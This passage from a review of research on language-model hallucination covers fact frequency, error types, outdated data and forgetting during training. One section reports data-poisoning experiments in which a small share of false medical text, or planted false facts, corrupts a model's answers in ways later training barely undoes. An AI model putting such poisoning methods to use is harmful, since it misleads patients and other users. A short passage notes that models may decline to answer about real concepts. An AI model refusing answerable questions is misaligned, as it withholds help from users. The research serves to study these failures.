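Since the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, guessing that it knows every one would do almost as well as the threshold. In Arabic, the 209 recalled facts below the threshold account for nearly all of the prediction errors (17% of 1,197 is about 200). The model therefore recalled nearly every Arabic fact above the threshold but also many below it, which suggests that a high count is enough for recall in Arabic but not necessary.

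Frequency predicts recall worst in Spanish, Catalan, French and Turkish, all of which use the Latin alphabet. One reason is that the counts are less accurate, because a search for a name spelled the same in English and French, such as "France" or "Paris", matches text in both languages. Liu and colleagues also think the model transfers facts from English, most easily where names look alike. In support, they found that the model's internal representations of rare facts were closer to their English versions when it got the facts right than when it got them wrong.

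Transfer may not explain all of these successes. Many of the correct rare answers concern a continent or a religion, and with so few options, a guess is often right. Liu and colleagues note that determining when each route operates would require controlled changes to the corpus.

### What else sets common facts apart

Common facts tend to be simpler, and documents probably state them more plainly. People also ask about them more often, so the web and the post-training data contain more questions about them. Any of these could raise accuracy even if how often a fact appears in the training data had no effect itself.

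Kandpal and colleagues tested the first possibility by looking at human answers. Some items in Natural Questions have answers from five people who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, and these people did best on the rarest facts. GPT-Neo showed the same trend when given the right paragraph. Questions about rare facts are therefore not harder to understand. The facts might still be harder to learn, but neither comparison tests this because both the people and the model could read the answer in the text.

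Retraining does not separate the other explanations, because deleting a document not only lowers the count by one but also removes a plain statement of the fact or a quiz question about it. A cleaner experiment would add invented facts to a corpus, all in the same wording, some once and others 10 or 100 times. This could be inexpensive with a model as small as the smallest Olmicro.

Without retraining, researchers can still adjust for a difference that they are able to measure. Take 100 common and 100 rare facts, all invented here, and suppose that the corpus states 80 of the common ones plainly but only 20 of the rare ones:

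| | Stated plainly | Stated awkwardly | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 70% of 80 | 40% of 20 | 64% |
| Rare facts | 60% of 20 | 30% of 80 | 36% |

The overall gap is 28 percentage points, but within each column it is only 10. The adjustment weights each column by its share of all the facts:

$$P(\text{recall} \mid do(\text{common})) = \sum_{z} P(\text{recall} \mid \text{common}, z)\, P(z).$$

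Here $z$ is the style of wording, and $do$ means that someone makes the facts common rather than observing that they are. Half of the facts are plainly worded, so common facts get $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.55$ and rare ones get 0.45. This leaves a gap of 10 points, and the other 18 points were due to wording.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, used this method on 32 models, all of an older kind that fills in a blank in a sentence. They tested whether a model picks the answer that appears most often in the same sentence as the subject, regardless of what the prompt means. For example, "Safari" occurs in 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google. They compared the most frequent answer with the second most frequent, both in sensible prompts ("Safari is a product of") and in prompts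 that call for a different answer ("Safari was sold to").

For the basic version of Google's BERT, being the most frequent partner raised the chance that the model chose a name by 18.5 percentage points. The presence of the exact sentence in the training data raised it by only 3. These estimates hold only if the researchers measured everything that affects both the counts and the predictions, an assumption that Elazar and colleagues call untestable. The analysis also required the training text, so they trained their own version of RoBERTa, a similar model, because the released version's data was not public.

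The OLMo correlations, by contrast, adjust for none of these differences. They are consistent with frequent exposure to a fact reducing hallucination, but would look much the same if plain wording were the cause instead.

### One fact, two orders

Another way to remove these differences is to compare two statements of the same fact. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, noticed that the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 accepts that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. Neither simplicity nor the number of documents that mention both brothers can explain the difference, because both are the same for the two statements.

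They collected thousands of such facts from Wikidata5M, a public database, using four relations that hold in both directions: siblings, spouses, twinned towns and shared borders. They counted how often each name appeared in Dolma, classed names with more than 100,000 occurrences as common, and sorted the less common names into three bands, the lowest going up to 1,000. They asked the model to confirm each fact in both orders, trying up to 36 combinations of alternative names, and counted the fact as recognised if the model accepted any of them.

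The table shows the share of facts that the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 recognised when they were posed as questions. Rare names are those in the lowest band.

| Relation | Common name first, rare second | Rare name first, common second | Both common, first order | Both common, second order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 70.9% | 45.0% | 66.6% | 67.3% |
| Sibling | 78.6% | 67.5% | 78.0% | 77.9% |
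| Twinned towns | 17.6% | 11.0% | 23.1% | 23.2% |
| Shared border | 14.7% | 14.1% | 67.4% | 67.6% |

The spouse gap of 26 points is far too large to be chance. McNemar's test, which He and colleagues used, considers only the facts that the model recognised in one order but not the other:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(N_{1} - N_{2})^2}{N_{1} + N_{2}}.$$

Here $N_1$ is the number of couples recognised only with the common name first, and $N_2$ is the number recognised only with the rare name first. There were 1,005 couples, so $N_1 - N_2$ is about 260 and $\chi^2$ is at least $260^2 / 1{,}005 \approx 67$, above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

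The gap shrinks as the rarer name becomes more common. For siblings it falls from 11 points in the lowest band to 5 in the next and 1 in the highest. In the lowest band, the gap for shared borders is too small to be significant.

He and colleagues suggest that well-known people are more often the subject of a sentence, so the model has been trained more on going from Diego to Raul than the reverse. Anyone could check this conjecture by counting subjects and objects in Dolma. The name counts are approximate because the version of Dolma they indexed has about 2.3 trillion tokens, less than half of what the largest OLMo 2 trained on. The frequency bands are so broad, though, that most of this error probably doesn't change which band a name falls in.

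The tests also used only true statements, so they can't rule out that a familiar opening name makes a model more inclined to answer yes. If it does, the model would also accept false claims about Diego more readily, and it would know no more about the brothers in one order than in the other. Ai2's *Olmo and equivalent facts* (2025) presents the result as a mechanism behind some hallucinations, which goes further than the experiment does, because the models confirmed statements and did not produce any.

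The same asymmetry appeared in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, although the counts came from Dolma, not from those models' undisclosed training corpora. The high correlations between public corpora suggest that names that are rare in Dolma are probably rare in the undisclosed corpora too.

### When a common association wins

If models tend to answer with the name that appears most often alongside a subject, as Elazar and colleagues found, they can also get a fact wrong even after reading it many times, as with Hodgkin and Oxford.

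In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested current models for errors of this kind. Each of their 2,925 questions describes a scientist in a way that fits two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. Without web search, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 in its non-reasoning mode. Gemini helped to write the questions, which may have favoured it. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, no model got more than 3.4% of the questions wrong.

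They also asked about the deciding fact for each scientist separately. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, in its low-thinking setting, answered both questions correctly in 76% of cases, but in 19% of those it still chose the wrong scientist. Such cases made up 61% of its errors, and the share ranged from 36% to 80% across the models. No model got both separate questions wrong in more than 5.5% of its errors.

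Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to associations that were more frequent in the training text than the ones the question calls for. In their model of the process, if $\pi_s$ is the frequency of the misleading association and $\pi_*$ that of the correct one, then roughly

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong answer})}{P(\text{right answer})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_*}.$$

Their example is the question of which physicist did *not* formulate special relativity, Einstein or Fermi. Text that links Einstein to relativity is so common that it may outweigh the "not". But the derivation assumes that the prompt's wording does not shift the balance between the two associations, which nearly assumes the failure it is meant to explain. A more general version allows a limited shift.

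Hu and colleagues did not count any of these associations, because the training corpora of the models they tested are undisclosed. Instead, they tested whether models prefer famous names, measuring fame by Wikipedia page views, page length and links. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, but every model made fewer errors on those. Claude in its low-thinking setting got 17% wrong when the wrong scientist was more famous and 34% wrong when not. If frequency causes the errors, it must be the frequency of particular associations, such as those between a person and a prize or university. Giving the same questions to Olmo 3 and counting those associations in Dolma 3 would test this directly.

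Models represent, at least roughly, how famous a name is. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appear in the 7.4 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining data. They then asked two Olmo models which name in each of many pairs was more popular, and turned each model's answers into a ranking. The 32-billion-parameter model's ranking had an average correlation of 0.80 with the counts. Wikipedia page views had a correlation of 0.76 with the same counts.

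Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow exposure more closely than real-world popularity, but they do not report how well the judgments match page views, which they would need to make that comparison. Their choice of names also raises the 0.80 correlation, because they took the 200 most frequent and 200 least frequent names of each type and left out the middle. The correlation falls to 0.51 among the frequent names alone and to 0.31 among the rare ones. With a correlation that low, the judgments would be a poor guide to which obscure subjects a model has learned too little about to answer questions on.

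### Wrong answers and refusals

Most of this evidence concerns accuracy, which does not distinguish refusals from hallucinations. The difference hardly matters in the experiments by Kandpal and colleagues, because each prompt began with four questions and their answers. A model that continues this pattern will nearly always offer an answer, so a low score mostly reflects false statements. An assistant can decline to answer, so a low score could reflect a great deal of hallucination or none.

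Theory also links hallucination to rarity. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) summarises a result that ties a model's rate of false statements to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. The result applies only to arbitrary facts, such as a novel's year of publication, which cannot be worked out from a general rule.

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) measured hallucination directly and found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how often a medical concept occurs in the test dataset and how often models invent a code for it. But a diagnosis that is rare in one set of clinical notes may be common on the web, so the result is mainly a reason not to use test-set counts in place of training-corpus counts.

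Jung and Gonen (2026) tested the extreme case in *PhantomBench*, using more than 60,000 concepts that do not exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry". They built the names from pieces of real ones and used infini-gram to discard any that occurred in Dolma. Any information a model gives about such a concept is by definition a hallucination. Llama 3.1 8B failed to abstain in 7.3% of cases, Qwen 2.5 in 9.1%, Mistral in 33.9% and Gemma 3 in 73.3%.

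The corpora of these four models are undisclosed, but they are unlikely to contain many of the invented names. All four models therefore had almost no exposure to the names, yet the rates differed by a factor of ten. Post-training is the most likely reason. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare facts, describes how training on human preferences can teach a model to hedge or decline when a question is obscure, to avoid the penalty for a wrong answer.

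The failure rate also depends on how the question is worded. Across the six main models that Jung and Gonen tested, it was 16.2% when they asked whether a concept exists and 33.4% when they asked what it means, which presupposes that it exists. The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. Llama's low rate may therefore come partly from a general tendency to decline, in which case its users would miss some correct answers about real concepts.

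## When a model says something false, was the truth in its training data?

It depends on the kind of falsehood. In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) put 10,923 prompts to 14 models and traced some of the false answers back to public corpora. When models gave US senators the wrong college, the right one was often in the corpora they searched, but those corpora seldom contained anything to support models' accounts of meetings between historical figures who could never have met.

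### Three classes of error

Ravichander and colleagues split each answer into single claims and checked each claim against a reference source. They then sorted a sample of the false claims by what a training corpus contained. An error is Type A if the corpus contained the correct fact, Type B if it contained the false claim or a statement that becomes false when taken out of context, and Type C if it contained none of these. An error can be both Type A and Type B. In their example, one corpus may contain news articles that give Barack Obama's birthplace as Hawaii and conspiracy websites that give it as Kenya.

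The tests they ran are looser than these definitions, and they differ from task to task:

| Task | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented software packages | No test | The package name occurs in the corpus | The name does not occur |
| Wrong colleges for US senators | The corpus has a Wikipedia article with the right college | The senator and the wrong college share a document, and a sample of ten documents supports the false claim | The senator shares no document with either college |
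| Invented historical meetings | For both people, a document gives the name with the dates of birth and death | Both names occur in one document | For at least one of the two, no document gives the name with those dates |

### Software packages

A Python program can import ready-made packages by name. Ravichander and colleagues asked models to write programs that solve problems from Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, and looked up each imported name in the official package index. The programs from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo assistant imported 73 different packages that do not exist. Of those names, 28 (38%) appeared in Dolma, OLMo's pretraining corpus.

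Few of those 28 matches are likely to be pages with false information. Ravichander and colleagues read the matching documents for five packages per model and found that some names belonged to a programmer's private file or to a function inside another package. Other packages had a different name in the index, or their makers had retired them. Some of the programs were not in Python. In these cases the document was correct and the model used the name in the wrong setting. Other matches may be coincidences, since one of OLMo's invented names, "your_project_directory", looks like a placeholder that readers of a tutorial should replace with their own. The remaining 45 names do not occur in Dolma, so OLMo probably assembled them from familiar parts.

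Only OLMo could be checked against its own training text. For the Llama models, Ravichander and colleagues searched C4, and for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they searched OpenWebText, another public collection of web pages. Llama-3-70B has the highest share, with 21 of 29 invented names found in C4, but this is not evidence that it copies more than OLMo does. Llama 3 was trained on nearly a hundred times as many tokens as C4 contains. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) reports that C4's filters discarded pages with code, so C4 is a poor place to look for package names.

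### Senators and impossible meetings

In the senator task, researchers ask a model whether anyone who represented a certain state in the US Senate attended a certain college. The correct answer is always no, but models often answer yes and name somebody. When asked about Kentucky and the University of Pennsylvania, the open-weight model Mixtral named John Breckinridge. Ravichander and colleagues analysed 500 such errors from OLMo and five Llama models. They report that for the Llama models, C4 commonly contained the senator's real college.

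This may not be a failure of recall, because a Type A label requires only one Wikipedia article. Even ten relevant documents were often too few for BLOOM, so one article doesn't ensure that a model learned the fact. The question is also harder because it starts from the state and the college, whereas a biography starts from the senator's name. A justified "no" requires ruling out every senator the state has had. Mixtral might have given Breckinridge's college correctly if asked for it directly. Asking each model the direct question would separate facts it never learned from facts it failed to use.

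For the meetings, Ravichander and colleagues paired famous people whose lives did not overlap. For example, they asked about the famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. They checked 100 invented meetings each from OLMo, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B and found that the two names rarely appeared in the same document. This is fairly strong evidence that OLMo's stories, at least, did not come from the corpus, because even a list of famous Europeans that included both names would have counted as Type B.

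Type A means something weaker here than in the other tasks, because hardly any document says that Nietzsche never met Watt. The model has to work it out from their dates. Llama 2 13B accepted 410 of the 1,500 made-up meetings, but the 7-billion-parameter version accepted only four and the 70-billion-parameter version only one. Meta presumably pretrained all three on much the same text, so the training data is unlikely to explain the difference.

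When a model summarises an article, the truth is in the prompt. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 false statements from the models that did best overall on this task. Of these, 83 misrepresented the article and 17 added something from outside it. OLMo produced 11 of the 17 additions. They also looked more closely at 50 of OLMo's errors and found that 46% were additions, often of a date or time. For each addition they could look up, they sampled ten relevant pretraining documents, and none supported it. This is a small sample, so some of the additions may still have had a source in the training data.

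A similar check on simplified texts found 65% of the invented terms somewhere in the pretraining data. That figure means little, because most ordinary words occur in a large corpus.

### Misconceptions and copied text

The idea that models repeat falsehoods from their training text predates these searches. The benchmark *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) asks questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Its hypothesis was that a model trained to imitate human writing will imitate human errors too. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, summarises the finding as models reproducing falsehoods that are common among people, as one would expect if the training objective has no built-in preference for truth. But a benchmark cannot show whether a particular false sentence was in the corpus, or whether the correct version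 appeared more often. Researchers could check both by counting each version in Dolma.

A model may also give a popular wrong answer because it sounds right. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test of whether a model follows truth or plausibility. The prompt contains claims that are obviously true or obviously false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". The model then has to judge claims whose plausibility is misleading, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During pretraining, models switched back and forth between following truth and following plausibility, so more training did not steadily improve their judgment. A wrong answer at one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence of a memorized falsehood, since a slightly later checkpoint might get the same question right.

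Memorization in the strict sense is repeating training text word for word, and a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is doing so. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, gave the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia short extracts from Wikipedia articles on four technical subjects to continue. They picked out every run of six tokens in which the model gave each token a probability of at least 0.9, then searched for each run in the Pile, Pythia's training data. Of the 4,701 runs, 1,909 (41%) occurred there. The share was 67% for drugs and 25% for nuclear physics.

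About a fifth of the runs occurred between one and 49 times, few enough for a person to read every source. The true share of copied runs is hard to determine. The search index split words into tokens differently from Pythia, which can cause the search to miss matches. But the prompts came from the Pile and the model often repeated parts of them, which adds matches.

Comparing Pythia's standard and deduplicated models gives some idea of what repetition does. The original Pile contains three copies of Wikipedia as it stood in March 2020. Cheng and colleagues measured how well the models predict versions of the same Wikipedia pages from different months. The standard models predict the March 2020 version best, by a clear margin. The deduplicated models show no sharp preference and predict somewhat older versions better, because the web pages in the Pile contain older copies of Wikipedia text.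 Deduplication also changed many other documents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra Wikipedia copies. Still, it suggests that a modest amount of repetition can determine which of several similar wordings a model reproduces most easily.

### When true and false versions compete

Scattered mistakes in training data do little harm, even if a model has no tendency to favor true statements, but a mistake repeated across many documents can become the model's most likely answer. Suppose 20 documents give Dorothy Hodgkin's birthplace. Ten correctly give Cairo, and each of the other ten gives a different wrong city. A model that simply copied these frequencies would give Cairo a probability of 50% and each wrong city 5%, so its most likely answer would be correct. If the ten wrong documents all gave Oxford, Cairo and Oxford would each have a probability of 50%.

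Krestnikov tested whether training favours the truth by more than this arithmetic predicts. The main experiments use small models trained from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score is the correct solution's share of the probability, compared with every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

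$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}.$$

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59%, nine points more than frequency alone would predict. Correct answers lost this advantage when all the errors of one type followed a single false rule. The score was then 48.8%, and the small shortfall from 50% nearly disappeared among solutions of equal length.

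The model then tends to prefer the more frequent version. When the consistent false version outnumbered the true one by 60 to 40, the model preferred it in 72% of pairs, and at 80 to 20, in 90%. Random errors had much less effect. When there were four random errors for every correct solution, the correct solution still had 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone.

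Krestnikov also replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo" in Wikipedia paragraphs. Models trained on an even mix of original and altered paragraphs did not prefer the originals.

The nine-point advantage is less certain than the lack of any advantage over a consistent rule. On the main set of problems, it appeared only in the largest of the four original models. Later runs with up to 3.08 billion parameters gave similar results, but the largest sizes were repeated fewer times. In a different experiment, the truth did have some advantage over a single false rule (the correct solution had 55.6%), and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. Krestnikov has withdrawn three claims from an earlier version of the paper. That version compared the correct solution with only one wrong solution at a time, which makes models look more truthful than they are when the errors take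 many forms.

These experiments leave out some complications of real corpora. Krestnikov kept the style of the true and false versions the same, but cites earlier evidence that models favour formal, well-written text when sources conflict. A model could therefore repeat a well-written false claim even if the true one appears more often in its training data.

### A small share of medical misinformation

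The 60-to-40 split describes text about one subject. A falsehood can have such a majority there and still be a tiny part of the whole corpus, especially if few documents discuss the subject.

Alber and colleagues (2025) trained models on copies of the Pile with false medical text added, to test how much damage a small share of false text can do. According to NYU Langone, an academic medical centre in New York, replacing or corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, also concludes that a small amount of misinformation can produce harmful models.

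In a training run as long as Pythia's, 0.001% would be three million tokens out of 300 billion. That could be a large part of what the corpus contains about one treatment.

"Harm" here refers to what the models wrote. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) note in *Misinformation Without Triggers* that reviewers with clinical expertise judged passages without knowing which model had produced them. The experiment therefore shows that the models wrote more dangerous text, but not how often patients or doctors would act on it. It also simulates a deliberate attack, whereas errors that gather on the web by accident are probably less uniform. If Krestnikov's results carry over to medicine, less uniform errors should have less effect.

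### What a model retains from a false story

A model can learn a false story without learning its exact words or numbers, which makes the source harder to trace. Tian and Rizoiu studied a rumour from the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. People on Facebook wrote that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. Police said that 183 people had faced legal action, and that 24 of them had been charged with deliberately lighting fires.

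Tian and Rizoiu further trained a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, on corrected versions of them or on unrelated text. They then asked for summaries and public briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. After training on the false posts, 15 of 36 answers included arrests for arson, compared with three after the corrected posts and one after the unrelated text.

Only seven of those 15 answers gave 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13. A researcher who searched the training text for "13 people were arrested for arson" would find no match and might well label the error Type C, although the model had learned the story from the posts.

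To find out which part of the posts led to the false claim, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately. Passages with the phrase "arrests for arson" led to the claim in 58% of answers with the correct number, 24, and in 67% with 183. Passages that described charges over deliberately lit fires never led to it with either number. Each condition had only 12 answers from one kind of model, but the difference between the two wordings is too large to put down to chance.

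Removing false text from later training does not seem to correct the errors it caused. In a separate experiment, Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capitals, such as Berlin for France. After more training on text that left out those countries, the models gave the false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121.

Training on the correct capitals worked better, but only for direct questions. After this training, models that had learned false capitals in place of the true ones preferred the true capital in at least 96% of comparisons. Tian and Rizoiu then tested them with a game in which the model answers questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule uses the answers to pick the capital from eight cities. The picks were right 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. With models that had the same extra training but had never learned false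 capitals, the picks were right 88.4% of the time.

Accuracy after correction was much higher, at 82.7%, when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them. This is closer to a typical web corpus, which usually contains the correct capital of France many times. The more worrying case is an obscure fact for which the corpus had only the false version.

### Facts that have gone out of date

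Some false answers come from documents that were correct when they were written. For example, a page from 2019 may name a football club's manager who has since been replaced. If the model still gives his name, the answer is wrong. If a search of the corpus finds both the old name and the new one, the error is both Type A and Type B under HALoGEN's definitions, but neither label shows that the problem is the age of the pages.

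Developers usually state a cutoff date for their training data. Cheng and colleagues compared this with what they call the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that the model fits best. To find it, they downloaded monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version:

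$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

Here $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ are the tokens of the text. Perplexity is low when the model gives the actual tokens high probabilities. For each month, Cheng and colleagues averaged perplexity over the pages, excluding the highest and lowest 2.5% of values, and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

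For three model families trained on the Pile, including Pythia, the method gave an effective cutoff of March 2020, which matches the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. The RedPajama model best fits Wikipedia versions from mid-2019, even though its training data includes a copy from March 2023. The first OLMo did somewhat better, with an effective cutoff later than RedPajama's but still earlier than its stated one.

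Most web text in the public corpora comes from Common Crawl, an archive that regularly saves copies of much of the web. A Common Crawl collection from 2023 contains many Wikipedia texts dating as far back as 2016, partly because other websites copy Wikipedia and never update their copies. One corpus, RefinedWeb, excludes Wikipedia's own site, yet a model trained only on RefinedWeb best fits versions of Wikipedia pages from around January 2020.

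Deduplication should remove most of these copies, but it often misses pages that differ only in spacing or citation numbering. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama were older than 2023. Old copies also tend to be consistent with one another, so they compete with the current page much as Krestnikov's consistent false rule competes with the truth.

Anyone with a model's weights and a set of dated pages can estimate its effective cutoff, and Cheng and colleagues got consistent results with as few as 100 pages per month. Explaining the result is harder. Marc Marone, one of the researchers, says in Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* that the team also analysed some closed models this way but could not verify the findings as they could for OLMo.

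The same article suggests that a model with an old effective cutoff may repeat outdated facts as if they were current. That is plausible, but Cheng and colleagues measured how well models predict the wording of pages and did not ask them any questions. A page can go through many small edits without a change to a given fact, such as a manager's name. A direct test would take facts that changed between 2019 and 2023, ask a model for the current answer, and count the documents in its corpus that give the old answer and those that give the new one.

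## How do the mix of sources and the stage of training affect hallucination?

A model can train on a correct statement and still get the fact wrong later. One document raises the probability of the right answer only slightly, and later training on other text undoes much of that gain. The mix of sources affects how often a fact recurs during training, although comparisons of mixtures rarely isolate this effect. Post-training can weaken facts the base model had learned and can also teach it false statements that occur in no published document.

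### When the right answer is always in the data

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) ruled out two explanations for a false answer: that the training data lacked the fact or that it stated the fact wrongly. They replaced web text with a knowledge graph, a database of triples such as (Dorothy Hodgkin, place of birth, Cairo). They turned each triple into a short string and trained models with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters only on these strings. They then gave each model the first two parts of a triple and had it supply the third. They counted a completion as a hallucination if it matched no triple in the training set.

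On a fixed dataset, models hallucinated less when they were larger or trained for longer. But even on the smallest dataset, about 6.5 million triples, the largest and longest-trained model still completed about 5% of its training triples incorrectly. Models needed at least 20 passes through the data to get close to the lowest hallucination rate possible for their size, whereas developers usually make one pass or a few. The best models were also about ten times larger than a standard scaling rule from 2022 recommends for that amount of training text.

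These figures don't carry over directly to web text. Each triple occurs once per pass, so a model needs 20 passes to see it 20 times, but it would see a fact stated in 20 web documents that often in a single pass. The lack of repetition probably also explains why a dataset ten times larger made models worse at a given size and number of passes. The larger dataset contained ten times as many facts to learn, and few of them helped the models learn the others.

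Some of the 5% came from the way the models chose their answers. Hron and colleagues had them draw each token at random according to its probability. Always taking the most probable token lowered the rate to about 1.5%. However, many questions had several right answers, such as the tracks on an album, and the models then named fewer of them. On triples outside the training set, no model's hallucination rate fell below 50%, and the rate began to rise after enough passes through the training data.

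### Are the remaining errors harder to detect?

Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to recognise false completions. For training data, they generated five completions per question and labelled each one by looking it up in the graph. They built the strongest detector by taking a copy of the language model and adjusting all its weights.

Hron and colleagues scored hallucination detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are false, and recall is the share of false answers that the detector flags. They found that the area was smallest for the largest, longest-trained models and concluded that hallucinations become harder to detect as models improve.

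At least part of this result is arithmetic. Suppose that a detector flags 80% of false answers and 5% of true ones, whichever model it examines. If half of a model's answers are false, the precision is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.5} \approx 0.94.$$

If only 5% are false, it is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 0.46.$$

The detector is equally good at telling true from false in both cases. Hron and colleagues mistakenly treat the area as independent of the share of false answers, though they acknowledge that this share strongly affected their detectors. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a large model's errors look more like its correct answers. Testing each detector on equal numbers of true and false answers would settle that. Either way, a detector for an accurate model will raise many false alarms for each error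 it catches.

### How a model gains and loses a fact

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), a different group from the developers of TrackStar, tracked individual facts through each step of training. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so that the facts could not have appeared in the model's earlier training data. They then resumed OLMo's pretraining from saved checkpoints and inserted the passages into its batches. This required OLMo's checkpoints, data order and the internal state of its training algorithm, all of which Ai2 had published.

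In one condition, the model trained on the same passage ten times, 100 steps apart. In another, it trained on a new paraphrase each of the ten times, and in a third, it trained on the passage only once. After each step, Chang and colleagues measured the log-probability the model assigned to the phrase that completes a test sentence. Some test sentences came straight from the passage, some paraphrased it, and some combined several of its facts.

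Each exposure to a fact raised its log-probability within 50 steps, after which the log-probability began to fall. Facts accumulated only because the next exposure came before the previous gain disappeared. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the 1-billion one, but a model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one trained on 170 billion. Longer pretraining thus seems to help by supplying more exposures, without increasing the gain from each one.

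To measure forgetting, they computed the share of the total gain that was left $t$ steps after the last peak:

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell_{\text{peak}+t} - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-probability of the correct phrase, and "before" means just before the first exposure. This share fell in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps:

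$$R(t_1) - R(t_2) \approx a \log\frac{t_2}{t_1}.$$

A larger $a$ means faster forgetting. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, the values were:

| Tokens read before the experiment | Exposures | Original sentence | Paraphrased sentence | Combined facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 billion | Same text | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 170 billion | Paraphrases | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 500 billion | Same text | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
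| 500 billion | Paraphrases | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 trillion | Same text | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 1.5 trillion | Paraphrases | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

A value of 0.25 means that the model loses a quarter of the peak gain with every tenfold increase in steps, if the logarithm is to base 10, which fits the gains left at the end of the runs. Repeating the same text gave larger gains at first than paraphrasing it, but the model forgot faster, and by step 2,000 it had retained about the same amount either way. Chang and colleagues think this helps explain why removing duplicates improves models. The support is weaker at the last checkpoint, where paraphrasing made no difference on paraphrased sentences and was associated with faster forgetting of combined facts.

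They also infer a "learnability threshold", an interval between exposures so long that the model loses everything it gained from one before the next arrives. A fact that recurs less often than that would never become a likely answer, however long training lasts. As a rough estimate, if the full gain is present one step after the peak and $a$ is 0.25, nothing would be left after 10,000 steps, or about 42 billion tokens at OLMo's batch size. A run of 400,000 steps would therefore have to include the fact more than 40 times at even intervals. This is the same order of magnitude as the 108 documents that best separated recalled from unrecalled English facts in OLMo 1.7, but the agreement may be a coincidence, since the thresholds for other languages ranged from 12 to 3,485.

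The threshold is an extrapolation. Chang and colleagues spaced all the repeated exposures 100 steps apart, and they measured probabilities without checking what the model would write. When they cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure had a larger effect, but the extrapolated point of complete forgetting came dozens of times sooner, measured in tokens. Two models trained on the same corpus with different batch sizes could therefore retain different facts.

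### Confident guesses about strangers

A model's first correct answers and its first confident errors may come from the same change. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models (44 million parameters by default) on invented biographies of 64,000 people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. Each test biography used sentence patterns that the model had not seen for that person, so the model could not succeed by reciting training text.

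The models first learned how common each birthplace or employer was overall. Their performance then stalled for a period almost proportional to the number of people before they began to learn which attribute belonged to whom. During the stall, they developed the attention patterns that link a phrase such as "was born in" to the person's name. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had passed the stall, the new model did not stall.

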